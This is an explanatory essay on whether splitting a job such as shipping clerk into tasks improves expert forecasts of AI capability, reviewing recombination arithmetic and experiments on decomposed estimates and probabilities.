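# Forecasting AI capabilities job by job or task by task: does breaking the question down improve expert forecasts?

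## What it means to forecast a job by its tasks

A capability forecast estimates when AI will be able to do something it cannot yet do. People often want such forecasts for whole jobs, and an expert can help produce one in two ways. In a direct forecast, the expert judges the job as a whole. In decomposition, the expert judges each part of the job separately, and a formula combines the answers into a figure for the whole job. The parts are called components, and the formula is called the recombination rule.

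Shipping clerks, for example, have ten core tasks, according to *Shipping, Receiving, and Inventory Clerks*, a profile in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They check deliveries against invoices, order and store packing supplies, prepare shipping documents, pack and label parcels, record shipment data, sort out damaged or missing goods, move materials around the building by handtruck or conveyor, make arrangements with carriers, choose routes and rates, and compute charges. The US had 862,200 of these clerks in 2024, according to O*NET.

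An interviewer could ask an AI researcher, "When will AI be able to do this job?" That is quick, but each researcher has to decide what the job consists of. One may picture a person typing at a desk, while another pictures a person pushing a loaded handtruck. If the interviewer instead splits the job into ten tasks and asks about each one, every researcher considers the same tasks. But the forecast then depends on ten judgements instead of one, each with its own error, and on a formula for combining them, which may be wrong.

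### Where the idea comes from

The idea of improving judgement by decomposition comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically. Howard Raiffa, one of its founders, described its spirit in 1968 as "divide and conquer": split a complex problem into simpler ones, think clearly about those, then "paste these analyses together with a logical glue". *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) quotes the passage and gives reasons to expect the method to work. People who go through the parts will consider more factors than people who jump to the answer, a computer can combine the parts better than a person can mentally, and the errors in the parts should partly cancel.

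Much of the argument depends on that last reason, which holds only if the errors are not all in the same direction. According to *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, methods that multiply the parts together are especially sensitive to correlated errors. An expert who is too optimistic about AI in general will probably be too optimistic about all ten of the clerk's tasks, in which case the errors won't cancel out.

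The list of tasks comes from labour economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why computers had raised the demand for educated workers. They looked at work from what they call a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and asked which of these a computer could do. They concluded that computers could do "routine" tasks, which a machine can carry out by following explicit programmed rules. People still had to do nonroutine tasks, for which nobody could write down the rules. The paper classes driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine. Computers can now do both, so a classification of tasks can become outdated.

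Daron Acemoglu and David Autor generalised this in 2011 into a model in which tasks are the basic units of production, workers or machines can perform them, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. In the usual version, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues explain in *AI and jobs* (2025), a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less, but cannot substitute one task for another. Every required task must be done to make the product, so even flawless shipping documents cannot make up for a pallet that nobody moves. This assumption matters for forecasting because it implies that a machine able to do nine of a clerk's ten tasks has not replaced the clerk.

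The tasks that make up a job change over time, which is a weakness of the framework and of forecasts based on it. Autor and colleagues could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that 60% came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name. A forecast made from today's list of a clerk's tasks doesn't account for later changes to that list.

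Most researchers who want such a list take it from O*NET, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. The current release, O*NET 31.0, has 18,838 task statements, with ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency. It has detailed data on 923 occupations, an average of about twenty tasks each, though shipping clerks have fewer. The database also groups tasks into broader "work activities" that different occupations share, such as "record shipping information". Under the criteria in O*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0. The clerks' profile also includes one supplemental task, comparing routes for their environmental impact. Its importance score is 67 out of 100, one point below the lowest core task. Whether to count it as part of the job is a judgement call that can change the forecast, as the arithmetic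 further down shows.

### Able to, or going to?

Whether AI can do a task (capability) is a separate question from whether employers will use it for that task (adoption). Adoption also depends on cost, regulation, habit and how hard it is to reorganise a warehouse. The clerks' answers in the survey behind the O*NET profile show how loosely the two are connected. Although the same machines are on sale throughout the country, 29% called their job highly automated and 17% said it was not automated at all. The profile also includes an official projection that the number of clerks will shrink between 2024 and 2034, but this is a forecast of employment and should not be used to score capability forecasts.

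The research group Epoch AI reviewed predictions of automation and found that most methods rate what AI could do in principle and neglect costs and incentives. Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate is an example. The review also found that only surveys of experts attach dates. The other methods produce exposure scores, which rate how far AI could perform or speed up a task or occupation. Without a year attached, a score of 0.8 cannot turn out right or wrong the way a forecast can.

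One of the two standard checks on forecasts that have dates is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur. Calibration alone doesn't show that an expert can tell likely events from unlikely ones. An expert who knows that 30% of such events happen can say 30% every time and be perfectly calibrated.

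The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. For each question, take the probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square the difference, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. If 30% of the events happen, an expert who says 30% every time scores 0.21, only slightly better than always saying 50%.

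### Putting ten answers back together

Suppose a panel has judged the clerk's ten tasks. For nine of them, it gives a 95% chance that AI will be able to do the task by 2030. For the tenth, moving materials around the building, it gives 20%. These figures are invented, and a real panel would probably also doubt that AI could do the packing. There are three obvious ways to combine the figures into a chance that AI will be able to do the job by 2030, and they give very different answers.

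| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (9 × 0.95 + 0.20) ÷ 10 | 87.5% | Expected share of the tasks that AI can do |
| Product | 0.95⁹ × 0.20 | about 13% | Chance that AI can do all ten, if the tasks are independent |
| Minimum | smallest of the ten | 20% | The highest that chance can possibly be |

The 87.5% average means that the panel should expect AI to manage 8.75 of the ten tasks, whether or not the tasks are independent. It is not the probability that AI can do the job, and a reader who treats it as one will overestimate that probability by a factor of more than four. Weighting the tasks by importance only moves the average to 87.7%, because the clerks' core tasks have similar importance scores, between 68 and 81.

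The product does answer the question about the job, but it assumes that success on one task doesn't change the chance of success on another. That is hard to believe for AI. One new model may bring several abilities at once, and a world in which robots push handtrucks around warehouses by 2030 is probably a world in which software also fills in the shipping documents. If the tasks go together like this, the true figure rises from 13% towards 20%, the chance for the hardest task. It can't go higher, because AI cannot do all ten tasks without doing that one. The ten numbers alone are also consistent with a figure below 13%, which could be as low as zero if the ways of failing never overlapped.

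So the ten answers show only that the chance of AI doing the whole job is between 0 and 20%. Where it falls in that range depends on how the tasks are related, which nobody asked the panel about. Asking about every pair of tasks would be laborious. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence points out that five variables have 10 possible pairings and eight have 28, and ten tasks have 45. It would be easier to ask first for the chance that AI can do the hardest task, then for the chance that it can do the other nine *given* that it can do that one. If the panel says 20% and then 90%, the chance for the whole job is 18%, without assuming that the tasks are independent.

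The rules also respond very differently to mistakes. If the panel was too optimistic about the nine easy tasks and each should be 90%, the average falls to 83% and the product falls from 13% to 8%. If instead the hard task should be 40%, the average rises only slightly, to 89.5%, but the product doubles. A forecaster using the product should therefore spend any extra time on the hard task, the one involving the handtruck.

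The forecast also depends on which tasks are listed and how finely the job is divided. Adding the supplemental task at 50% lowers the average by about three points but halves the product. Splitting the job into more tasks also lowers the product if experts keep giving each task the same high probability. Ten independent tasks at 95% each give the whole job a 60% probability, while twenty give it 36%, even though the clerk's work is no harder when it is split into more tasks.

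### The job waits for its last task

If a job requires all of its tasks, AI can do the job on the day it becomes able to do the last remaining task. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot do and that therefore keeps it from doing the whole job.

Requiring every task to be within AI's reach pushes the job's date later than most people would guess, even when no task stands out as hard. If a job has ten independent tasks, each with the same probability *p* of being within AI's reach by a given year, the job's probability is *p*¹⁰. For that to reach 50%, *p* must be about 93%. The job has only about a one in a thousand chance in the year when each task has a 50% chance.

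Suppose a job requires ten tasks, and an expert's uncertainty about when AI will be able to do each one is a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years. If the tasks are independent, the median date for the job is about 2042, when AI has a 93% chance of being able to do each task and about a 50% chance of being able to do all ten. With twenty tasks, the median would be about 2044. If AI becomes able to do all the tasks at the same time, the job's median date is 2035 as well. Whatever the dependence between tasks, the job's median date cannot be earlier than the median date for any required task. An expert who gives an earlier year for the job than for one of its required tasks has contradicted themselves or has two different jobs in mind.

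The second possibility is real, because "all tasks" may be too strict a definition. Autor and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a worker does. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation. A warehouse could likewise replace the handtruck with a conveyor. In that case the product and the minimum, which both treat the tenth task as indispensable, give too low a figure for the job. The right response is to remove the dispensable task from the list, if anyone can identify it in advance, rather than to switch to the average.

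### What a fair test needs

The arithmetic shows how decomposition can go wrong, but an expert who forecasts the whole job at once may be making the same mistakes without writing them down. Finding out whether direct forecasts are any better requires an experiment, and a fair one has to meet four conditions.

Both groups must forecast the same target, which is easy to get wrong with jobs. Epoch AI distinguishes full automation of a task from partial automation, where the worker only gets faster, and from deskilling, where the task needs less skill. It finds that much of the literature blurs these together. If one group forecasts when warehouses will have no clerks and the other forecasts when software could in principle fill in a form, the difference between their dates doesn't measure the effect of decomposition.

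A study also needs a control group that makes direct forecasts, preferably with participants assigned at random. Asking the same people to forecast both ways is weaker, because their first answer influences their second.

The third condition is equal effort. Answering ten questions takes longer than answering one, and the extra thought might improve a forecast even if the expert didn't break the job into tasks. A fair test therefore compares an expert who spends an hour forecasting ten tasks with one who spends an hour forecasting the whole job.

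Finally, the outcomes must be known for more than one job, because the score on a single job mostly reflects luck. If AI cannot do the clerk's work by 2030, the 87.5% forecast gets a terrible Brier score of 0.77 and the 13% forecast gets an excellent 0.02. If AI can do it, the two scores are almost exactly reversed.

Armstrong and colleagues came close to this design half a century ago, though their participants estimated recorded quantities instead of making forecasts. They split 151 business students at random within their classes. Half got direct questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the US produced in 1969, and half got the same questions in parts. Answering in parts could have taken more effort, since the tobacco question had fourteen blanks in that form and only one in the direct form. The experimenters therefore told everyone in one group of 51 students to use the full fifteen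 minutes. Students in the direct group could still split up the problems on their own, though few of them wrote down any calculations. The experiment therefore compared people made to decompose with people left to use their own method, and anyone designing a survey of AI experts has to choose between the same two approaches.

No published trial appears to have met all four conditions with AI experts and an AI capability. The cleanest evidence still comes from experiments like the tobacco example, including those MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) ran to find out when the method helps, reported in *Judgmental Decomposition*.

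## Experiments on estimating quantities in parts

By the early 1990s, decomposition had a reputation as a safe method, partly because of Armstrong's 1975 experiment. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that it helped only with numbers that are both very large and unfamiliar. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and asked them about ten quantities whose true values are in almanacs and fact books. They randomly assigned people to answer either direct questions or versions split into components, and collected 1,078 estimates. People in the decomposed group got half as many questions as the others, which limited the difference in workload.

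The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the correct answer divided by the smaller. If the correct answer is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1. To summarise a group, they took the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratios), which limits the effect of one very wrong guess.

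| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
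| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, world | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, which the paper calls "extreme", and worse on three of the four others. The error ratio fell by a median of 19.78 on the extreme questions and rose by a median of 4.58 on the others. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the first figure as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but it is a difference between two ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a typical improvement of about fourfold on the extreme questions, and errors about one and a half times as large on the others.

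A few questions account for most of this. Among the extreme questions, the gains for area, accidents and wheat are statistically significant, while those for shoes and trousers could be due to chance. Among the others, estimating in parts clearly hurt accuracy only on the Argentine immigrants question, and it produced a small but statistically significant gain on the coin question.

The most striking number in the table, 1.86 for car accidents, also conflicts with other figures in the paper. MacGregor and Armstrong report that a quarter of those who worked from components estimated about 1.2 million accidents or fewer, a twentieth of the correct answer, and that another quarter estimated 63 million or more. Errors that large in half the group would push the geometric mean of the group's errors above 2.5 whatever the other half answered, so either the 1.86 or the quartiles must be wrong. The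 direct group still did much worse, since three-quarters guessed about 1.5 million or fewer.

### When the parts are as hard as the whole

Decomposition failed on the question about Argentine immigrants because people had to multiply together components that were no easier to estimate than the answer itself. The middle half of the direct answers ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000 a year, and the middle half of the decomposed answers from about 4,000 to 550,000. One component was the US population, but the median estimate of it was off by only a factor of two. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, people disagreed as much about each component as about the whole, and their errors on the components were not independent.

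By contrast, breaking the question down helped people estimate world wheat production, and the error ratio fell from 45.71 to 6.92. Hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of four billion bushels, but people agreed much more closely about the components.

The results may also be mixed because decomposition tended to raise people's answers. On eight of the ten questions, it raised both the lower and the upper quartile. Higher answers are better when direct guesses are far too low, as with car accidents, but worse when direct guesses are about right or too high, as with Argentine immigrants. Some of the method's success may therefore come from raising answers on extreme questions where direct guesses happened to be too low.

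### Confidence, and a rule for when to decompose

MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people for the probability that their answer was within 10% of the truth. The direct group expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and 10.9% were. The decomposed group expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Overconfidence was lower in the decomposed group, at 23.6 percentage points compared with 28.0, but only because people who worked through the parts were less confident.

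MacGregor and Armstrong drew up a procedure from these results. An analyst first asks people how much they know about the quantity, or how accurately they expect to estimate it. For important problems, the analyst also measures the spread of their direct answers. If uncertainty is high, the analyst tries the question on 20 people and considers decomposition if the top quarter of their answers averages seven digits or more. Finally, the analyst compares the spread of the direct answers with that of the components and of the recombined answers, and keeps the direct method if its spread is smaller.

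The seven-digit threshold is fairly arbitrary. Whether a quantity meets it depends on the unit, since the distance from New York to San Francisco has four digits in miles and nine in inches. MacGregor and Armstrong also first set the threshold at eight digits and lowered it after looking at earlier data. Under the eight-digit threshold, the area of the United States would not have counted as extreme.

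A worse problem is that comparing spreads measures agreement, and people can agree on a wrong answer. Direct guesses about car accidents were closer together than decomposed ones, so an analyst following the procedure would have kept the direct method for the question where that method did worst.

### What the other experiments found

The results of the 1975 experiment had been much more favorable to decomposition. Armstrong and colleagues made 13 comparisons across three groups of students, and decomposition did worse than direct estimation in only one comparison. For tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the decomposed ones. But on a question about how many postcards Philadelphia high-school students had sent in to win a free rock concert, the median decomposed answers were still wrong by factors of 148 and 185 in the two groups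 that got it.

The gain also varied widely between groups. On tobacco, decomposition cut the median error ratio from 103.2 to 2.1 in the first group, from 18.0 to 7.4 in the second, and from 9.0 to 5.7 in the third, which was told to use the full fifteen minutes. The extra time may have narrowed the gap by improving the direct estimates. The third group also got reworded questions in a different order, so the comparison cannot show that time made the difference, but it is a reason to take the equal-effort condition seriously.

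MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, tested how much structure people need. They asked 16 questions, such as how many people US hospitals employ, with five levels of help:

- a full list of components and instructions for combining them
- the same list without the instructions
- a request to list relevant factors and estimate each one
- a request only to list the factors
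- no help

Accuracy and agreement between people generally improved with more structure. But the researchers had written the full list themselves, and they warn that in practice the person making the estimate must write it.

MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed this experiment and found the same split between types of question. On six questions with extreme answers and wide disagreement, the typical error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for decomposed ones. On five questions with smaller answers and close agreement, decomposition was slightly worse, with a ratio of 2.3 against 1.8 for direct estimates. They had chosen these groups after seeing the data, so they needed a new experiment. They also cite *The use of decomposition in probability assessments of continuous variables* (Hora, Dodd and Hora, 1993), in which decomposition did better than direct estimation on three quantities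 of at least eight digits.

The strongest evidence against decomposition came in the same year, from Henrion, Fischer and Mullin's *Divide and conquer* (1993). They asked people to give five fractiles, which are values that the true answer has a stated chance of falling below, instead of a single number. One group did this directly, a second used components that the experimenters supplied, and a third chose its own. Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's middle estimates or on their calibration, and it made no difference who chose the components.

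The direction of the errors did change, with direct answers tending to be too low and decomposed answers too high. In the direct group, many true values fell above the 99th fractile, where only one in a hundred should, and in the decomposed groups many fell below the 1st. The same upward shift appears in MacGregor and Armstrong's quartiles, and it may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A method that raises people's answers will look very effective on questions where direct guesses are far too low, but useless on a set where raising them overshoots about as often as it helps.

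Later reviews are cautiously favourable. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), which Armstrong co-wrote, lists 17 comparisons of decomposition with other approaches. In the nine that report the size of the effect, decomposition reduced error by an average of 35%. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than those for car accidents or tobacco.

*Judgmental forecasting* (2006), a review of 25 years of research by Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, found surprisingly few studies comparing decomposed forecasts with a control group. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes their assessment at length. One exception was a 1990 experiment by Edmundson on extending a time series, such as monthly sales. His program, GRAFFECT, had people identify the trend and the seasonal pattern before forecasting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports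 that the resulting forecasts were more accurate than unstructured judgement and about as accurate as statistical methods. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the components are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired.

### How errors combine

The same method can help on one question and hurt on another because errors multiply when components are multiplied. If two components are each 20% too high, the result is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If ten are each 20% too high, the result is more than six times the correct answer.

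Errors that multiply are easier to handle as logarithms, which add. On a base-10 scale, an error of 0.3 means being wrong by a factor of 2, an error of 0.6 by a factor of 4, and an error of 1 by a factor of 10. Suppose a direct estimate has a standard deviation of 0.8 on this scale, a factor of about 6, and that someone splits the question into four components with a standard deviation of 0.3 each. If *n* components each have standard deviation *s*, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, then

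standard deviation of the result = *s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and the result is 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, which is better than the direct estimate. If they correlate at 0.5, the result is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, which is worse. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.26, which is not high for four guesses by the same person.

Under this formula, four independent components beat the direct estimate only if each has less than half the direct estimate's error, or less than 0.4 in this example. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.25. Ten independent components have the same limit, so a finer split helps only if it makes each judgement much more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong note that participants in the study by Henrion and colleagues said the components were easier to estimate than the whole. The study still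 found no gain, perhaps because the components were not easier by enough.

In *The Sum and Its Parts*, Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas created correlated errors in the laboratory. They used forecasts from 597 students to predict total demand for two products. Some students forecast the total directly and others forecast each product. In another group, each student forecast only one product, and the researchers added up the forecasts of randomly paired students.

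When demand for the two products rose and fell together, the average error was 124.4 for direct forecasts and 120.4 when one person forecast both products, a difference that could be due to chance. The error fell to 111.7 when a different person forecast each product. The researchers attribute this to a person's tendency to misjudge both products in the same direction, which keeps the errors from canceling. A panel forecasting AI could therefore give different tasks to different experts.

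Kremer and colleagues also found a case where decomposition did badly however they organised it. When demand for one product rose as demand for the other fell, total demand hardly changed, so it was easier to forecast than demand for each product. People who forecast the total directly had an average error of 19.2, compared with 39 to 59 for forecasts built from the parts.

### What averaging many people removes

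Surveys rarely rely on one expert, and averaging many answers removes part of the error. Each person's error has an individual part, which varies from person to person, and a shared part, perhaps because everyone reads the same news. Averaging *m* people's answers divides the standard deviation of the individual part by √*m* but does not change the shared part.

Suppose the direct error of 0.8 in the example above consists of a shared part of 0.48 and an individual part of 0.64 (0.48² + 0.64² = 0.8²). Suppose also that each component's error of 0.3 consists of a shared part of 0.18 and an individual part of 0.24. The table shows the result when 25 people answer and an analyst averages the logarithms of their estimates.

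| Method | One person | Average of 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Four components, shared errors unrelated to each other | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Four components, shared errors all in the same direction | 0.87 | 0.73 |

For a single person, the estimate in the bottom row is only a little worse than a direct estimate. For the group it is much worse, because averaging removes most of the individual errors but leaves four shared errors that add up. Even with thousands of people, the direct error stays at 0.48 and the error in the bottom row at 0.72.

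Shared error can also be the reason to decompose. The ratios of 99.3 and 3.0 in the reanalysis of the 1988 experiment are for group averages, so most of the individual error had already cancelled out. The remaining error was a mistake shared by the whole direct group. On those questions, decomposition removed most of it by giving people a way to reach the answer without making that mistake.

Decomposition can introduce a shared error, because everyone who works from the same list of components will miss whatever the list leaves out. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* therefore recommends averaging several people's estimates and, where possible, splitting the same problem in more than one way. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people can learn to make their own decompositions, which would supply some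 variety. They also found that one wrong fact in a component can seriously bias the estimate.

### From almanacs to AI

Two features favoured decomposition in these experiments. People were very uncertain about the answer, and they could judge the components much better than the whole. Forecasts of AI share the first feature, but it is less clear that they share the second. Someone with no idea how much Polaroid film Americans used in 1970 could still say how big a typical family was and make a reasonable guess at how many families owned a camera. Armstrong and colleagues had deliberately chosen components about which people had fairly good general information, whereas the government wrote its list of a shipping clerk's tasks to describe the work, not to make AI easier to forecast.

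Some of those tasks are probably easier to judge than the whole job. Software that records shipment data already exists, and an expert can check how well it works. But it is still hard to forecast when a robot will be able to move goods around any warehouse, and an AI researcher may know less about warehouses than about AI. Lawrence and colleagues expect decomposition to do harm in that situation.

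Forecasts of dates also lack the problem that decomposition solved best. People guess badly at numbers in the millions because they have no feel for them, but a year such as 2035 is easy to grasp, so the seven-digit rule does not apply. An AI expert's direct forecast may still be biased, but these experiments give no reason to think that decomposition would push it in the right direction.

The participants were also students and newspaper readers recalling facts about the present or recent past. AI researchers know far more about their subject, which should make their judgements of individual tasks better. But they may share more assumptions, in which case averaging would remove less of their error.

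How the parts combine also matters. In a product, guessing too high on one component can make up for guessing too low on another. But the date when AI can do a whole job depends on the last task it becomes able to do, so being too pessimistic about the paperwork does not offset being too optimistic about the handtruck. The last task is also likely to be the one AI is furthest from doing today, so experts have the least evidence about the component that matters most.

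## Experiments on estimating probabilities in parts

Forecasts of AI are usually probabilities, which follow stricter rules than the almanac quantities do. A probability cannot exceed 100%, and the chance of one event often depends on whether another has happened. There are two main formulas for building a probability from parts, and they are prone to different errors.

The law of total probability splits a question according to whether some related event happens. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that AI will be able to move goods around any warehouse by 2030 (*A*), and thinks it depends on whether robots can reliably handle unfamiliar objects by 2028 (*B*). She judges the chance of *B*, the chance of *A* if *B* happens, and the chance of *A* if it doesn't. Then

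P(*A*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* given *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*A* given not *B*)

With invented figures of 30%, 55% and 5%, the answer is 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 20%.

A chain of conditional probabilities suits an outcome that needs several things to happen:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

The 18% forecast for the shipping clerk's job came from a short chain of this kind.

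The law of total probability gives a weighted average of two conditional probabilities, so the answer always lies between them, and averaging reduces the effect of a wild guess about either one. Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of events offers no such protection, and each added event lowers the answer unless the forecaster is certain of it. Experiments support decomposing probabilities most clearly when the parts are averaged, while most criticism of the method concerns chains.

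### Averages do better than chains

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how much random error a decomposed probability inherits from its components. Random error is the part that changes when the same person answers the same question again. A simplified version shows how it works. If every judgement has an independent random error with standard deviation *s*, the error in the recombined probability is roughly

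*s* × √[(P(*A* given *B*) − P(*A* given not *B*))² + P(*B*)² + P(not *B*)²]

Suppose *s* is 10 percentage points for both the direct judgement and each component, and *B* has a 50% chance. If the probability of *A* is 60% with *B* and 40% without it, the recombined error is about 7 points, a useful gain. If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, the error is about 11 points, slightly worse than judging *A* directly, because most of any error about *B* carries over to the answer. Conditioning on an event that nearly settles the question therefore helps only if the forecaster can judge that event better than the question itself.

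In two experiments, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) compared graduate business students' direct probability estimates with probabilities recombined from estimates conditioned on a related event. The students answered the same 32 general knowledge questions twice, so the researchers could check how much their answers changed. The researchers measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, like the Brier score. The recombined probabilities were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones.

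Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute the improvement to the arithmetic, which cancels some random error and makes overly extreme probabilities less common. Both effects could occur even if the students understood the questions no better. If people say 95% too often, an analyst could get some of the same benefit by asking for the probability directly and moving it towards 50%, which would take one question instead of three.

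Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, found no benefit from breaking down real forecasts. They had 36 people forecast simple events and compound events, meaning combinations of simple ones. They also collected probabilities for the separate events, some of them conditional, and calculated the compound forecasts from those. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones and separated likely events from unlikely ones no better.

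People also did about as well on compound events as on simple ones. Wright and colleagues count this against divide and conquer, since splitting up a question gains little if people don't find the whole question harder. The response format mattered more. Of the 36 people, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. The researchers had also expected people whose probabilities obeyed the rules of probability to be more accurate, but found only a weak relationship.

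These results don't directly contradict those of Kleinmuntz and colleagues. Kleinmuntz's students answered factual questions using an average. Wright's participants forecast real events, and the researchers combined their answers into compound forecasts, which lack an average's pull towards the middle. Nobody appears to have run both formulas on the same set of forecasts, so it is unclear whether the formula or the type of question explains the different results.

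### Theresa May, Coca-Cola and Rafael Nadal

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, scored decomposed forecasts against real events. In April 2019 they brought 96 people into a laboratory in Spain and asked them whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call elections in the next 30 days, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink in that time, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants earned more money for better forecasts.

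Each person began with a direct probability. They then judged how high a chance of success the decision-maker would demand before acting, and how high that chance really was. Finally, they answered the direct question again. The researchers put the two components together using four recombination rules. Suppose a participant thinks May would call an election only if she had at least a 60% chance of winning, and puts her actual chance at 30%. The rules give these forecasts:

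| Rule | How it works | Chance that May calls an election |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | She acts if the actual chance is above the required one, and otherwise doesn't | 0% |
| Ratio | actual ÷ (actual + required) | 33% |
| Logit | e^actual ÷ (e^actual + e^required) | 43% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Probability that the actual chance is above the required one, allowing for errors in both | Between 0 and 50%, and nearer 50% if the participant claims little knowledge |

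The last three rules all did better than direct forecasting on the Brier score, and none was clearly best. The expected utility rule did worse than direct forecasting. It forecasts with certainty based on a slight difference between two rough guesses, so it gets a perfect score when right and the worst possible score when wrong.

Recombination improved forecasts on average, but it helped the weaker participants and harmed the best. The effect was largest under the logit rule, where it is almost inevitable. Because both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the rule can never produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%. This limit greatly helps people who confidently backed the wrong outcome and hurts those who confidently backed the right one.

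Gomez and colleagues did not test whether moving each direct forecast part of the way towards 50% would do as well as recombining the parts. Their experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of thinking about May's motives from the benefit of being less confident. Around half the recombined forecasts also scored worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

The experiment also had only three outcomes for its 288 direct forecasts, so a rule that happens to lean the right way on two of the three events will look good for most participants. The paper's statistical intervals describe differences among answers to these three questions and can't show what would happen with three others.

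Nearly 64% of participants gave at least one direct forecast that pointed the opposite way from their own components, for example by saying May would probably call an election even though they thought her chances were lower than she would demand. When asked the direct question again, about 30% changed their answer, and their Brier scores improved by 0.05 on average. However, these participants chose to revise, and no comparison group answered again without first going through the components, so the improvement may have come from decomposition or just from more time to think.

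Gomez and colleagues also picked out the participants who were consistent on all three questions and averaged their recombined forecasts, which scored 0.194. Averaging usually improves a score by itself, and the paper gives no score for the average of the same people's direct forecasts, so recombining may not explain why 0.194 is so much better than 0.25. Another reason for caution is that Wright and colleagues found only a loose connection between coherence and accuracy.

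### Tournaments, human and artificial

Forecasting tournaments have far more outcomes to score. They also made decomposition popular, because Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner described it as a key habit of superforecasters, the people with the best tournament records. This habit is usually called Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, looked for signs that forecasters broke questions into parts in their written reasoning. They used a language model to score 55,463 explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, including "Fermi Breakdown". The explanations came from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. A composite of the scores predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters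 over a season. Over 90% of the statistically significant correlations between single patterns and accuracy were in the expected direction. Both results describe the patterns as a group, so they don't show whether breaking questions down helps. The explanations also leave out any parts that forecasters worked through only in their heads.

A commenter on the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* points out that even a strong correlation for that one pattern could reflect effort instead of decomposition. To separate the two, the post's author suggests an experiment in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question and a random draw decides whether they must decompose it. Together they could finish 70 forecasts in under six hours.

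Seventy questions are probably too few, judging by a larger test on AI. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an AI agent write three to five informative sub-questions for each of 500 questions about real events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main question. Gemini's Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 with only the ordinary research. Forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of random resamplings, which is suggestive but just short of the usual 95% standard.

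If human scores vary as much as Gemini's did, a trial that splits 70 forecasts evenly between two methods would detect only a very large effect. The margin of error on each average would be about 0.07, roughly eight times the difference that Bosse and colleagues found.

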